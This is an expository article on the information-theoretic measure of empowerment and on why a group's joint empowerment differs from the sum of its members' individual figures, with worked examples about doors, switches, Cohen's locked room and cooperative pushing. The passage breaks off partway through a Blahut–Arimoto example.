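# Joint empowerment of several agents and why it differs from the sum of their individual empowerments

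## Empowerment as the capacity of a channel from actions to outcomes

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions could influence what that agent later observes. The agent may be an animal, a person, a robot or a program, because the calculation needs only the actions it can take, the things it can sense, and the probabilities that link them. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in *Empowerment* (2005). They wanted one quantity to stand in for many specific signs of being well placed, such as the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group or the money in a person's bank account, all of which give the agent more options. Researchers have since used empowerment to drive artificial agents that have no assigned task. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig,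 2026) examines it as one way to measure the power that people keep when AI systems act around them. Agents that share a world also have an empowerment as a group, which usually differs from the sum of their individual empowerments. The group measures all build on the single-agent case.

### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

The mathematics comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which a sender transmits a signal, noise may corrupt it, and a receiver tries to work out what the sender sent. Suppose a console has a dial with eight settings, each of which lights a different one of eight lamps. An operator turns the dial, and an observer sees only the lamps.

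Entropy measures uncertainty about a quantity before anyone observes it. For a quantity X that takes the value x with probability p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

If the operator is equally likely to choose any of the eight settings, the entropy of the setting is 3 bits, which is the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to identify one setting out of eight. If the operator always chooses setting 5, the entropy is zero. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after someone has observed Y. Mutual information is the drop from the first figure to the second. With A for the setting and S for the lamp,

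I(A; S) = H(A) − H(A|S) = H(S) − H(S|A).

On the working console, the lamp identifies the setting exactly, so the mutual information is 3 bits. Suppose a fault joins the wires in pairs, so that settings 1 and 2 light the same lamp, settings 3 and 4 light another, and so on. An observer who sees a lamp still has 1 bit of uncertainty about which of two settings lit it, so the mutual information falls to 2 bits.

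Mutual information depends on the operator's habits as well as on the console, because an operator who never leaves setting 5 conveys nothing even if every lamp works. Channel capacity removes the habits by taking the best case:

C = max I(A; S), over all distributions p(a).

The capacity depends only on p(s|a), the probability of each lamp given each setting. Capacity also has a direction, unlike mutual information. People carry umbrellas when they expect rain, so umbrellas and wet streets share a lot of information, although carrying an umbrella does not make the street wet. Finding a capacity requires setting the input freely and observing the outcome. In *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) therefore treat the channel as describing the effects of interventions, which rules out any common cause of action and outcome.

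### The definition

Klyubin and colleagues put the agent at both ends of the channel. Starting at time t, the agent carries out a sequence of n actions, Aⁿ. The world responds, and the agent then reads its sensor, S. Its n-step empowerment is

E = max I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ), over all distributions p(aⁿ).

Empowerment is the most information that the final sensor reading could give about which action sequence the agent chose. It is zero when the agent's choice of actions makes no difference that the agent can perceive, however many actions it has.

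In a deterministic world, empowerment is log₂ of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can bring about. Each action sequence leads to exactly one sensor reading, so H(S|Aⁿ) is zero and the mutual information equals H(S). This entropy is greatest when all the possible readings are equally likely, and the agent can make them so by spreading its choices evenly over them. The working console therefore gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and the console with paired wires gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv from the same year, considers an agent on an endless grid that can step in four directions or stay put. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, so it has log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, for one step and log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits, for five.

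The definition takes a maximum over action distributions because, in a noisy channel, an agent that uses every action equally often may convey less information than the channel allows. Suppose settings 1 and 2 of the console still light lamps 1 and 2, but each of the other six settings now lights one of those two lamps at random, with equal probability. If an operator uses all eight settings equally often, both lamps are equally likely, so H(S) is 1 bit. But six of the eight settings leave the lamp to chance, so H(S|A) is 0.75 bits and the mutual information is only 0.25 bits. An operator who uses only settings 1 and 2 gets the full 1 bit, which reflects the two outcomes the operator can reliably choose between.

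Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, make the same point with an agent that has 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state and the last to another. Choosing actions uniformly at random gives about 0.08 bits, while the maximum is 1 bit. They also compare random action with the maximum in a small world with a dead-end state, using action sequences of increasing length and expressing the results as an effective number of distinct outcomes. From a state with two real choices, the number for random action falls from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five steps, because most of the 32 possible sequences end in the dead end, while the maximum stays at 2. In noisy worlds, researchers usually find the maximum with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts with equal probabilities and repeatedly shifts weight towards the actions whose outcomes differ most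 from the average. The computation grows quickly because the number of sequences multiplies with every added step.

### What an agent could do and what it does

The maximizing distribution is used to score a situation, not to predict the agent's behaviour. An operator who has kept the dial on setting 5 for twenty years still has 3 bits of empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare the calculation to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains, meaning the body and what it could be made to do.

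Even an agent that acts to increase its own empowerment does not draw its actions from the distribution used to calculate it. The agent scores the states it might move to and heads for the best one, using the random-looking distribution only to calculate each score. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) describes standard controllers of this kind as relying on two separate action distributions, one for probing and one for acting, and proposes a way to merge them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that the two can differ greatly, because maximizing capacity favors varied actions, whereas someone who pursues a goal sensibly tends to settle on one course. The calculation also doesn't depend on which outcomes the agent wants.

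An agent can also be wrong about its options. If the operator believes the dial is broken, the console still has a capacity of 3 bits, but the same calculation applied to the operator's beliefs gives zero. *Active Inference* (2026) calls this second figure subjective empowerment. Most of the work on groups assumes that the probabilities are known, so it concerns the actual capacity.

### Choices that change the number

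An empowerment value is hard to interpret without knowing how it was set up, and the most obvious choice is the horizon n. In their companion paper of 2005, Klyubin and colleagues mapped a maze of 10 by 10 cells at several horizons. At one step, the cells scored between 1 and 2.32 bits, and only the walls right beside the agent affected the score. At ten steps, they scored between 4.50 and 6.41 bits, and the cells with the highest scores tended to be those with the shortest average path to all other cells. Anything beyond the horizon has no effect on the score. If the horizon is so long that the agent can reach all 100 cells from anywhere, every cell has the same score of log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", since an agent that can do everything from everywhere has no reason to prefer one place to another.

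Empowerment depends just as much on what the agent senses. The same 2005 paper adds a box to the open grid, which the agent can push by walking into it. If the sensor reports only the agent's own position, five-step empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as without the box. If the sensor also reports the box's position, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because paths that end in the same cell may leave the box in different places. The agent's physical abilities are the same in both cases. If the box cannot be moved, empowerment drops slightly near it, to a minimum of 5.86 bits, whether or not the agent senses the box. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes this choice of what to sense in its definition of empowerment, as a matrix that selects the parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. A definition for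 a group also has to specify whose sensor counts.

The outcome can be either the final reading or the whole series of readings. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the whole series. In one of their examples, a person may flip one of seven switches, or none, at each of three steps. With eight options per step, this gives 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. The final switch positions alone can form only 64 patterns (those with at most three switches changed), which gives 6 bits. Both figures are correct, but comparing one person's 9 bits with another's 6 would be a mistake because the outcomes are defined differently.

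The original definition also requires the agent to choose its whole action sequence in advance and carry it out without responding to what it observes. This is called open-loop control. In closed-loop control, each action may depend on what the agent has seen so far. This gains the agent nothing in a deterministic world with a known starting point, because its observations tell it nothing new. For noisy worlds, Salge and colleagues' 2013 expectation that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios now looks doubtful. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) trained both kinds of agent on grids that push the agent in a random direction after every step. On the largest, a 25-by-25 grid of four rooms, the open-loop agent could reach the equivalent of 4.7 distinct states in 25 steps (about 2.2 bits), compared with 45.9 (about 5.5 bits) for the closed-loop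 agent. These are estimates from trained agents, so the exact capacities may differ somewhat, but the closed-loop agent did better in all seven comparisons the paper reports, across five grids.

When an agent reacts to what it observes, its actions depend on its earlier observations, and mutual information would count that dependence as influence. The closed-loop definition therefore uses directed information, which sums over time steps the information that the actions so far provide about the newest observation, beyond what the earlier observations already provided. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) credit this version to Philippe Capdepuy in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* and start from it because it is more general.

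Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows about the state of the world when it begins. For example, a switch with two positions may be wired to two lamps either straight or crossed, with equal probability. An operator who can see the wiring has 1 bit of empowerment in either case. An operator who sees only the lamps has zero empowerment, because each switch position lights each lamp half the time. Klyubin and colleagues proved in their 2008 paper that, in general, knowing more about the starting conditions never lowers empowerment averaged over those conditions, and may raise it.

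### A second agent in the same world

If a second agent controls the wiring and chooses each time whether it is straight or crossed, which lamp lights depends on both agents' choices. Neither agent's channel to the lamps can then be described without mentioning the other agent. Capdepuy and colleagues study this situation in *Perception-action loops of multiple agents*, which extends the single-agent framework to several agents acting on one environment.

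Even the first agent's own empowerment is now ambiguous. It is 1 bit if the second agent never touches the wiring, and zero if the second agent sets the wiring at random without the first agent seeing it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues study one person and one robot. They average over the robot's actions according to its policy and measure the person's empowerment in the resulting world, so the value depends on the robot's policy.

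The empowerment of the two agents together could be defined as the sum of their individual empowerments, or as the capacity of the channel from their two actions, treated as a single input, to the lamps. These definitions differ in what the other agent is assumed to do while one agent's influence is measured, and in whether the two can coordinate their actions or must choose independently.

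## Why the joint figure is not the sum

A door opens only if two people, A and B, both turn their keys. Together they can open the door or keep it shut, so the pair has 1 bit of empowerment over whether it opens. A's own empowerment depends on what B does. If B never turns the key, A's key makes no difference and A has 0 bits. If B always turns it, A alone decides whether the door opens and has 1 bit. The same holds for B, so the individual figures add up to 0 bits if each is calculated assuming the other never turns, and 2 bits if each is calculated assuming the other always turns. The pair has 1 bit in both cases.

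### Two capacities for the pair

Capdepuy and colleagues, in *Perception-action loops of multiple agents*, treat the two agents as senders on a multiple-access channel, which is a channel in which several senders' inputs jointly determine one output. The channel consists of the probabilities p(r|a,b) of each outcome given both actions. For any way of choosing the actions, the joint information I(A,B; R) is how much the outcome reveals about the pair of actions. It has two different maxima:

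Joint capacity = max I(A,B; R), over all distributions p(a,b)

Independent-action capacity = max I(A,B; R), over distributions of the form p(a)p(b)

Joint capacity allows any statistical dependence between the two agents' actions, while independent-action capacity requires each agent to choose without regard to the other's choice. Because joint capacity also allows independent choices, independent-action capacity can never exceed it.

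On the two-key door, the pair's capacity is the same with or without coordination. If A always turns the key and B turns half the time, the door is open half the time and the pair gets its full 1 bit without coordinating. The capacities differ when the outcome is a total. Suppose each person may put a one-kilogram weight on a scale or leave it off, so that the scale reads 0, 1 or 2. Acting independently, they do best if each adds the weight half the time. The readings then have probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼, which gives 1.5 bits. If they coordinate, they can make all three readings equally likely and get log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. Capdepuy and colleagues study this channel, which they call the binary erasure channel.

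Capdepuy and colleagues let R be the full state of the environment after one step, rather than one agent's sensor. Every sensor gets its information from that state, so no agent can learn more about the two actions than the state contains. The joint figure is therefore an upper bound for any sensor, although it may include effects that no agent in the group can perceive.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020) uses the same maximum over all agents' actions as a training reward. It calls this the agents' collective empowerment "if seen as a single organism", and notes that it is an upper bound on the empowerment of each agent. The bound holds however one measures the individual's empowerment, as long as the outcome is the same, because the group can do anything that one of its members can do. But it applies to each member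 separately, so it does not establish how the collective figure compares with the sum.

### Three baselines for one member

The assumption about B that goes into A's empowerment is the baseline, and there are three common choices.

With a fixed baseline, B takes one stated action b throughout, and A's empowerment is

max I(A; R | B = b), over all p(a).

With a noise baseline, B acts at random according to some p(b), and whoever reads the outcome doesn't see what B did. B's choices then blur A's influence in the same way as any other noise, and A's empowerment is

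max I(A; R), over all p(a).

With a known-action baseline, B also varies, but whoever reads the outcome knows B's action. A's empowerment is then an average over B's actions:

max I(A; R | B), over all p(a), where I(A; R | B) = Σ p(b) I(A; R | B = b).

The two-key door has a different sum under each:

| Baseline | B's behaviour | A's empowerment (bits) | Sum for A and B (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
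| Fixed | never turns | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed | always turns | 1 | 2 |
| Noise | turns half the time, unseen | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Known-action | turns half the time, seen | 0.5 | 1 |

The door stays shut if A does not turn and opens half the time if A does. A conveys the most information by turning two-fifths of the time, so that the door opens one time in five. The entropy of the outcome is then 0.722 bits. B's randomness accounts for 0.4 bits of this, and the remaining 0.322 bits, which come from A, are the noise figure. The known-action figure is simpler because A has full control when B turns, which is half the time, and none otherwise.

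The known-action baseline describes A's influence as it would look to someone who later had a record of B's actions. A still chooses its own actions without knowing B's. As Capdepuy and colleagues point out, an agent cannot know what another is doing at the same moment unless both draw on some common source of information.

Recent work on AI uses more than one of these baselines. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues average over a robot's policy, which is a noise baseline. If the policy is deterministic, the robot's behaviour adds no noise and the baseline becomes a fixed one. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* uses two baselines in one procedure. To choose a move, an agent predicts its next state by assuming that all the others do nothing, then scores that state by its empowerment there, which is computed with the others' actions as noise.

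*Intrinsic Motivation for Encouraging Synergistic Behavior* (2020) rewards agents for joint effects that differ from the prediction obtained by composing each agent's effects when acting alone. Of the three baselines, the fixed one with an idle partner is closest to the one in this reward. By that standard, the two-key door is clearly synergistic, since neither person achieves anything alone. With a helpful partner as the baseline, the pair's joint empowerment is less than the sum of their individual empowerments.

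### Why the joint information lies midway

The noise and known-action baselines have an exact relation to the joint information. It holds for any given pair of action distributions, before any maximizing, and it comes from the chain rule for mutual information:

I(A,B; R) = I(A; R) + I(B; R | A).

An observer who sees the outcome can first work out what it reveals about A's action while B's is still unknown. Then, with A's action known, the observer can work out what the outcome reveals about B's. So the chain rule measures A against a noise baseline and B against a known-action baseline. The observer could equally well start with B:

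I(A,B; R) = I(B; R) + I(A; R | B).

Adding these two equations and halving the result gives

I(A,B; R) = ½ [I(A; R) + I(B; R)] + ½ [I(A; R | B) + I(B; R | A)].

The joint information is therefore exactly midway between the sum under the noise baseline and the sum under the known-action baseline.

To find how far it is from each, consider how much B's action and the outcome together reveal about A's action. The chain rule allows two expansions of this quantity, which must be equal:

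I(A; B) + I(A; R | B) = I(A; R) + I(A; B | R).

If the agents act independently, I(A; B) is zero, so A's known-action figure exceeds A's noise figure by I(A; B | R). Substituting this into the chain rule gives

joint information = I(A; R) + I(B; R) + I(A; B | R)

joint information = I(A; R | B) + I(B; R | A) − I(A; B | R).

The term I(A; B | R) measures how much the two actions reveal about each other to someone who knows the outcome. It is never negative. In the two-key door example, the agents choose independently, so A's action reveals nothing about B's to someone who doesn't know the outcome. But someone who knows that the door stayed shut and that A turned its key can infer that B did not.

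Suppose A and B each turn half the time. The door opens a quarter of the time, and the joint information is the entropy of that outcome, 0.811 bits. Each person has 0.311 bits under the noise baseline and 0.5 bits under the known-action baseline, so the sums are 0.623 bits and 1 bit. The joint information is 0.189 bits more than the first sum and 0.189 bits less than the second.

This noise sum is a little lower than the 0.64 in the table because both people turn half the time here, while the table uses the best frequency for each, two-fifths. The joint information is midway between the two sums only when all the terms use the same distributions. When each figure is maximized separately, this relation can fail. It fails for the door, where the sums in the table are 0.64 and 1 and the joint capacity is 1.

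The gap is largest for a staircase light with a switch at each end, which is on when exactly one switch is up (the XOR rule). If both people set their switches at random, the joint information is 1 bit, but the light gives no information about either switch alone, so the noise sum is zero. Someone who knows the position of one switch can work out the other from the light, so each person has 1 bit under the known-action baseline and the sum is 2 bits. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the same structure, in which one letter contains an encrypted message and another contains the instructions for decrypting it. Someone who has only one of the letters learns nothing about the message.

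Under a fixed baseline, each person at the staircase also has 1 bit, whichever way the other switch points. Empowerment over the light is therefore subadditive (the group's figure is below the sum) under the fixed and known-action baselines, and superadditive (above the sum) under the noise baseline. Calling a group "more than the sum of its parts" has no definite meaning here without a stated baseline.

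The chain rule can also divide the joint information into shares that add up to the total. Each member's share depends on the order in which the rule takes A and B, but the total does not. Averaging over the orders gives the Shapley value, a rule for sharing the proceeds of cooperation. *Cores of Cooperative Games in Information Theory* (Madiman, 2008) describes it as one way to formalize a fair allocation. At the two-key door, with both people turning half the time, each person's share is the average of 0.311 and 0.5 bits, or 0.406 bits.

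With three or more agents who act independently, the joint information still lies between the two sums, but usually not midway. If three switches control one light in the same way and all three people act at random, the noise sum is 0, the known-action sum is 3 and the joint information is 1.

### When the actions are correlated

If A and B coordinate, I(A; B) is no longer zero and has to stay in the equation:

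joint information = I(A; R) + I(B; R) + I(A; B | R) − I(A; B).

The identity holds for any two sources of information about a third quantity. *Information-Theoretical Analysis of the Neural Code in the Rodent Temporal Lobe* applies it to an animal's direction of movement and running speed. If neurons respond to particular combinations of the two, their activity carries more information about the pair than the sum of what it carries about direction and speed separately. If speed predicts direction, the information about the pair is less than that sum.

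For agents, I(A; B | R) is the information added by combining their actions, and I(A; B) is the amount subtracted because their actions duplicate each other. Suppose the two people at the door always act together, both turning half the time and neither turning otherwise. The door now reveals both actions exactly, so the first two terms add up to 2 bits. But the actions are copies of each other, so I(A; B) is 1 bit and the joint information is 1 bit. The known-action sum is zero, because someone who already knows what B did learns nothing more about A from the door. The joint information is still midway between the two sums, since that result did not require independence, but the known-action sum is now the smaller one.

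In this example, the 1 bit for I(A; R) includes the effect of B's key, which turns whenever A's does, so it is not A's empowerment. Empowerment concerns what happens when A's action is set freely, but here a common plan determines both actions. Individual figures from correlated behaviour therefore measure how well each action predicts the outcome, which can be much more than that action contributes.

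The two extra terms can also cancel. If the people on the staircase always move their switches to matching positions, choosing up or down at random, the light never comes on. The switch positions then give no information about the light, either individually or jointly. The combination term and the duplication term are each 1 bit, so the difference between the whole and the sum is zero.

Partial information decomposition shows a further limit of reading the terms as combination and duplication. It splits the information that two sources carry about a target into four parts: redundant information that either source provides, information unique to each source, and synergistic information that only the two together provide. The sum of the individual figures counts the redundant part twice and omits the synergistic part, so the joint figure minus the sum equals synergy minus redundancy. Riedl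 and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, warn that such whole-minus-sum scores can be negative even when a system has synergy, because redundancy lowers them.

On some accounts, agents who act independently can still have redundancy. Liardi and colleagues explain that this "mechanistic redundancy" comes from the way the outcome depends on both sources, so it can occur even if the sources are unrelated. In the door example, either person can keep the door shut by not turning. Riedl and Rosas use a rule that sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual figures. For two people who each turn half the time, it gives 0.311 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy, so synergy is larger by 0.189 bits. Riedl and Rosas treat the rule as an upper bound on redundancy outside the special case it was designed for, so another method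 might give less redundancy and less synergy.

Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 ways to make this split and find no consensus on which is best. Some properties that researchers want from such a measure are provably incompatible. Comparing a group's figure with its members' sum avoids this dispute because it requires only the difference, which is the same under every method whose parts add up correctly.

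### A ceiling on independent action

The door showed that a pair can exceed the sum of its members' figures if the baseline is an idle partner. If the baseline is the most helpful partner action, a pair who act independently can never exceed the sum. Write F(A) for A's best fixed-baseline empowerment, meaning the largest value of max I(A; R | B = b) over all of B's possible actions b, and F(B) for the same quantity with the roles reversed. Then

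independent-action capacity ≤ F(A) + F(B).

The proof starts from the chain rule, I(A,B; R) = I(A; R) + I(B; R | A). When the agents act independently, knowing B's action cannot reduce the information R gives about A's action, so I(A; R) ≤ I(A; R | B). The joint information is therefore at most I(A; R | B) + I(B; R | A). The first term is an average over B's actions, so it cannot exceed the largest value for any single action of B, which is at most F(A). By the same reasoning, I(B; R | A) is at most F(B). The joint information is therefore at most F(A) + F(B) for every pair of independent distributions, including the pair that achieves the capacity.

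The argument extends to any number of agents by revealing their actions to the observer one at a time. Madiman reports a stronger property, which Te Sun Han established for channels with many independent senders. It concerns how much the outcome reveals about the inputs of a set of senders to someone who knows everyone else's inputs. Adding a sender to a set raises this amount by no more than adding the same sender to a smaller set within it would. Economists would call this decreasing marginal returns. The figure for two merged teams with no members in common is therefore at most the sum of their separate figures, provided each separate figure assumes that the observer knows what the other team did.

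The staircase light has a capacity of 1 bit, below its ceiling of 2 bits. If two people each control a separate lamp, the capacity is 2 bits, which equals the ceiling.

Joint capacity can exceed the ceiling, the sum of the best fixed-baseline figures, if the agents coordinate. The proof needs independence only for the step I(A; R) ≤ I(A; R | B). When the agents coordinate, A's action also carries information about B's, so I(A; R) can exceed I(A; R | B) by as much as I(A; B). Joint capacity can therefore exceed the ceiling by at most I(A; B), which measures how much the agents coordinate.

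### Ten people and one exit

Political philosophers have described a similar gap between individual and collective freedom. In *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983), G. A. Cohen imagined ten people in a locked room with one key. Any one of them may use the key to leave, but the door then closes for good on the other nine. In Cohen's story nobody leaves. Cohen argued that each of the ten is free to go but that they are collectively unfree, much as individual workers might be able to rise out of their class although the class as a whole could not.

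In *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, Schmidt (2020) compares this room with another in which everyone can leave in turn. In both rooms, each person is free to leave. If a society's freedom is just the total of its members' freedoms, the groups in the two rooms seem equally free, which is hard to accept.

Each prisoner in Cohen's room can choose to stay or leave while the other nine stay put, which gives 1 bit each and a sum of 10 bits. Together they can bring about only eleven outcomes, since either nobody leaves or exactly one of the ten does. Their joint capacity is therefore log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits. In the other room any combination of people can leave, which gives 2¹⁰ outcomes and a joint capacity of 10 bits. The individual figures sum to 10 bits in both rooms, so the difference between the rooms appears only in the joint figure.

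Schmidt prefers to keep adding up individual freedoms but to revise the account of individual freedom, drawing on the republican tradition in political philosophy. On this view, a person is less free if others have uncontrolled power over that person's options, even if they never use it. Each of Cohen's prisoners has such power over the rest.

Changing the baseline has a similar effect. Suppose each of the other nine tries to leave half the time, and when several people try at once, one of them, chosen at random, gets out. A prisoner who tries to leave now succeeds about one time in five. Each prisoner's empowerment falls from 1 bit to about 0.11, and the total for all ten falls from 10 bits to about 1.1. The room, which was subadditive against the fixed baseline, is therefore superadditive against this noise baseline. This only partly matches Schmidt's view. If the others almost never try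 to leave, the noise baseline gives each prisoner nearly 1 bit again, whereas Schmidt holds that their power to leave is enough to reduce a prisoner's freedom.

Another response would count a freedom only if everyone can exercise it at once. Schmidt rejects this, citing John Gray's objection that a telephone network cannot carry calls from all its subscribers at once, but nobody would say that this limit makes them unfree. Joint capacity avoids the objection because it is a matter of degree. If ten subscribers share five lines, and each can either call or not call, there are 638 possible combinations of callers, which gives 9.32 bits. This is not much less than the 10 bits they would have with a line each.

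With a single line, the network has the same 3.46 bits as Cohen's room, although the room is plainly worse. The two differ over three steps if the outcome is the whole series of events. The line becomes free again after each step, so the subscribers have 3 × log₂ 11, or 10.4 bits. The prisoners can choose only whether someone leaves, who it is and when, which makes 31 possible histories, or 4.95 bits.

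### Two people pushing on one quantity

So far coordination has made little difference to the totals. It matters more when people affect the same quantity and noise partly hides the result. Suppose two people push a cart on a rough track. Each can push forwards or backwards with varying force, and the outcome is the sum of their pushes plus random noise. Each person's push has a limit on its average power, meaning its mean square, and x is the ratio of this limit to the power of the noise.

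A person acting alone has a capacity of

½ log₂(1 + x) bits,

which is Shannon's formula for a channel with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. The partner in this baseline does not push, but any other constant push would give the same figure, because it shifts every outcome by the same amount. The fixed baseline is therefore unambiguous here, unlike at the door.

If both push independently, their average powers add up. Madiman gives the general formula for independent senders, which for two people with equal power is

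½ log₂(1 + 2x).

If they coordinate, they can always push in the same direction with the same force. The combined push is then twice as large, and since power is the square of the push, it has four times the power:

½ log₂(1 + 4x).

Independent pushes do worse than coordinated ones because they cancel about as often as they reinforce each other. In Madiman's model of hostile senders who combine to jam a channel, their coordinated power is the square of the sum of the square roots of their individual powers. The same arithmetic applies to people who cooperate.

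At x = 1, each person alone has 0.5 bits of empowerment, so the sum is 1 bit. The two have a capacity of 0.79 bits if they act independently, which is less than the sum (subadditive), and a joint capacity of 1.16 bits if they coordinate, which is more (superadditive).

The midway result also holds for these numbers. If B pushes at random and nobody sees the pushes, A faces noise of power 1 + x instead of 1. A's figure drops to ½ log₂(1 + x/(1 + x)), which is 0.29 bits at x = 1. The noise sum is 0.58 and the known-action sum is 1, so their midpoint is 0.79.

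Coordination beats the sum only when the signal is weak enough. The pair is superadditive if

½ log₂(1 + 4x) > 2 × ½ log₂(1 + x),

or 1 + 4x > (1 + x)². Expanding the square and cancelling leaves 2x > x², so the condition is x < 2. For independent pushes, the same comparison is 1 + 2x > 1 + 2x + x², which is never true, as the ceiling on independent action requires.

When the noise is strong, a single push barely shows in the outcome, and doubling it makes a large difference. Each person can place the cart quite precisely alone when the noise is weak. A partner who pushes the same way extends the range of positions, but this adds only about 1 bit to the capacity, however small the noise becomes. As the noise shrinks, the sum of the two separate figures still grows twice as fast as either one.

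### Larger groups

For n people with the same power, the three figures are

Sum of fixed-baseline figures: n × ½ log₂(1 + x)

Independent-action capacity: ½ log₂(1 + nx)

Joint capacity: ½ log₂(1 + n²x)

With x = 1, they come to the following, in bits:

| People | Sum of individual figures | Independent-action capacity | Joint capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.16 |
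| 4 | 2.00 | 1.16 | 2.04 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 1.29 | 2.35 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 1.73 | 3.33 |
| 100 | 50.00 | 3.33 | 6.64 |

A coordinated group's joint empowerment is greater than the sum of its members' individual empowerments for groups of up to four people, and less than the sum for groups of five or more. Effective power grows with the square of the group's size when people coordinate, but only in proportion to its size when they push independently, so ten coordinated people have the same capacity as a hundred independent ones.

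Larger groups can stay superadditive if the signals are weaker. The general condition for superadditivity is 1 + n²x > (1 + x)ⁿ. Three people meet it if x is below about 1.37, ten people if x is below about 0.47, and a hundred people if x is below about 0.067. When n²x is far below 1, a coordinated group's joint figure is roughly n times the sum of its members' figures, so a crowd can move something that none of its members could noticeably affect. But for any fixed x above zero, the sum grows in proportion to n while the joint capacity grows only with the logarithm of n, so a large enough group is always subadditive.

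The members all act on one shared quantity, which can hold only a limited amount of information whether or not the noise is Gaussian. If the outcome has only K possible values, a group of any size has at most log₂ K bits. If each of n members has at least e bits alone, the sum is at least n × e, which exceeds log₂ K once n is greater than log₂ K divided by e. For example, a committee of nine that can only approve or reject a proposal has at most 1 bit jointly. If we measure each member's empowerment with the other eight votes evenly split, that member's vote decides the outcome, so each has 1 bit and the sum is 9 bits.

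Groups avoid this limit only if the set of possible outcomes grows as members join. When each new member controls a part of the world that nobody else affects, such as a separate lamp, joint empowerment rises by that member's full empowerment and equals the sum of the individual empowerments at any group size.

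## The group as one agent under a shared plan

A person with two hands has one empowerment, because one mind chooses what both hands do. On one view of group empowerment, a crew or a firm also has one empowerment, because its members are treated as the actuators (the parts that act on the world) of a single controller. The group's empowerment would then be its joint capacity, which is the most it could influence the outcome if the controller could choose any combination of its members' actions.

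### One controller with many hands

Treating a group as one agent requires little change to the mathematics. Salge and colleagues note that one actuator variable can always stand for several actuators, even independent ones. For example, two hands that can each take four positions can be treated as one actuator with sixteen. *Perception-action loops of multiple agents* uses the same model for two agents and for one agent with two actuators, since in both cases two actions together determine the environment's next state. The probabilities don't show whether one body or two produced the actions. Capdepuy (2010) observes in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* that once the actions may be correlated, the two senders are equivalent to the single user of an ordinary channel.

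The single-agent measure already combines actions in this way over time, because it treats a sequence of actions as one input. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) gives an example in which an agent chooses 0 or 1 twice and the environment then shows whether the choices differed. Neither choice has a visible effect by itself, so the one-step figures add up to zero, but the two choices together have 1 bit of empowerment. We don't normally assess an agent's first and second moves as if they belonged to separate parties, so a defender of joint capacity can ask why two crew members who carry out one plan should be treated differently.

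Some groups come close to having a single controller. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) draws on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that organized groups can be agents in their own right. It describes fully automated corporations whose AI members could be copies of one model and share information at very high bandwidth. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) call a group a collective agent if its behavior can be predicted by treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal. One of their examples is a common design for learning programs, in which an "actor" picks the actions that a "critic" rates highly, while the critic learns only to predict rewards accurately. Neither part aims at the reward itself, but together they behave like one agent that maximizes it.

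### Three attractive properties

Bringing another agent into the shared plan never lowers joint capacity, provided the outcome of interest stays the same, because the group can always have the newcomer keep doing what it did before. Adding another agent to the environment, however, can lower joint capacity. Capdepuy and colleagues place two agents in a narrow corridor, where each can step left, step right or stay put, but they cannot share a tile. With two empty tiles between them, the agents can reach nine arrangements in one step, which gives 3.17 bits. Side by side, they block some of each other's moves and can reach only six, or 2.58 bits.

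In a deterministic world, joint capacity counts each outcome the group could bring about once, however many joint actions lead to it. In the corridor, the agents have nine combinations of moves in either position, but when they stand side by side, four of the nine leave them where they were, so those four count as one outcome.

Third, the maximum is easy to search for. For a fixed channel, mutual information is a concave function of the distribution over joint actions, so a mixture of two plans gives at least the weighted average of what each plan gives separately. No local maximum is therefore lower than the global one, and a method that keeps increasing the mutual information will approach the true maximum. This guarantee does not hold when the agents act independently. "Both go left" and "both go right" are each trivially independent, because nobody's action varies, but tossing a coin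 to choose between them coordinates the agents' actions perfectly. The set of independent distributions is therefore not closed under mixing, and finding the best one is not a convex problem, as Capdepuy notes.

### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm in a canoe

Two people, A and B, paddle a canoe towards a fork in a river. Each steers left or right. If they agree, the canoe takes the branch they chose. If they disagree, the current carries it into either branch with equal probability. Capdepuy and colleagues study an abstract version of this situation, which they call the "binary totalistic channel".

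The algorithm searches for the distribution p(a,b) over the four joint actions that makes the branch r most informative about them. It starts by giving each joint action a probability of 0.25. Every pass then begins by computing the average outcome,

q(r) = Σ p(a,b) p(r|a,b),

which here is ½ for each branch. Next, the algorithm scores each joint action by how far its outcomes depart from that average:

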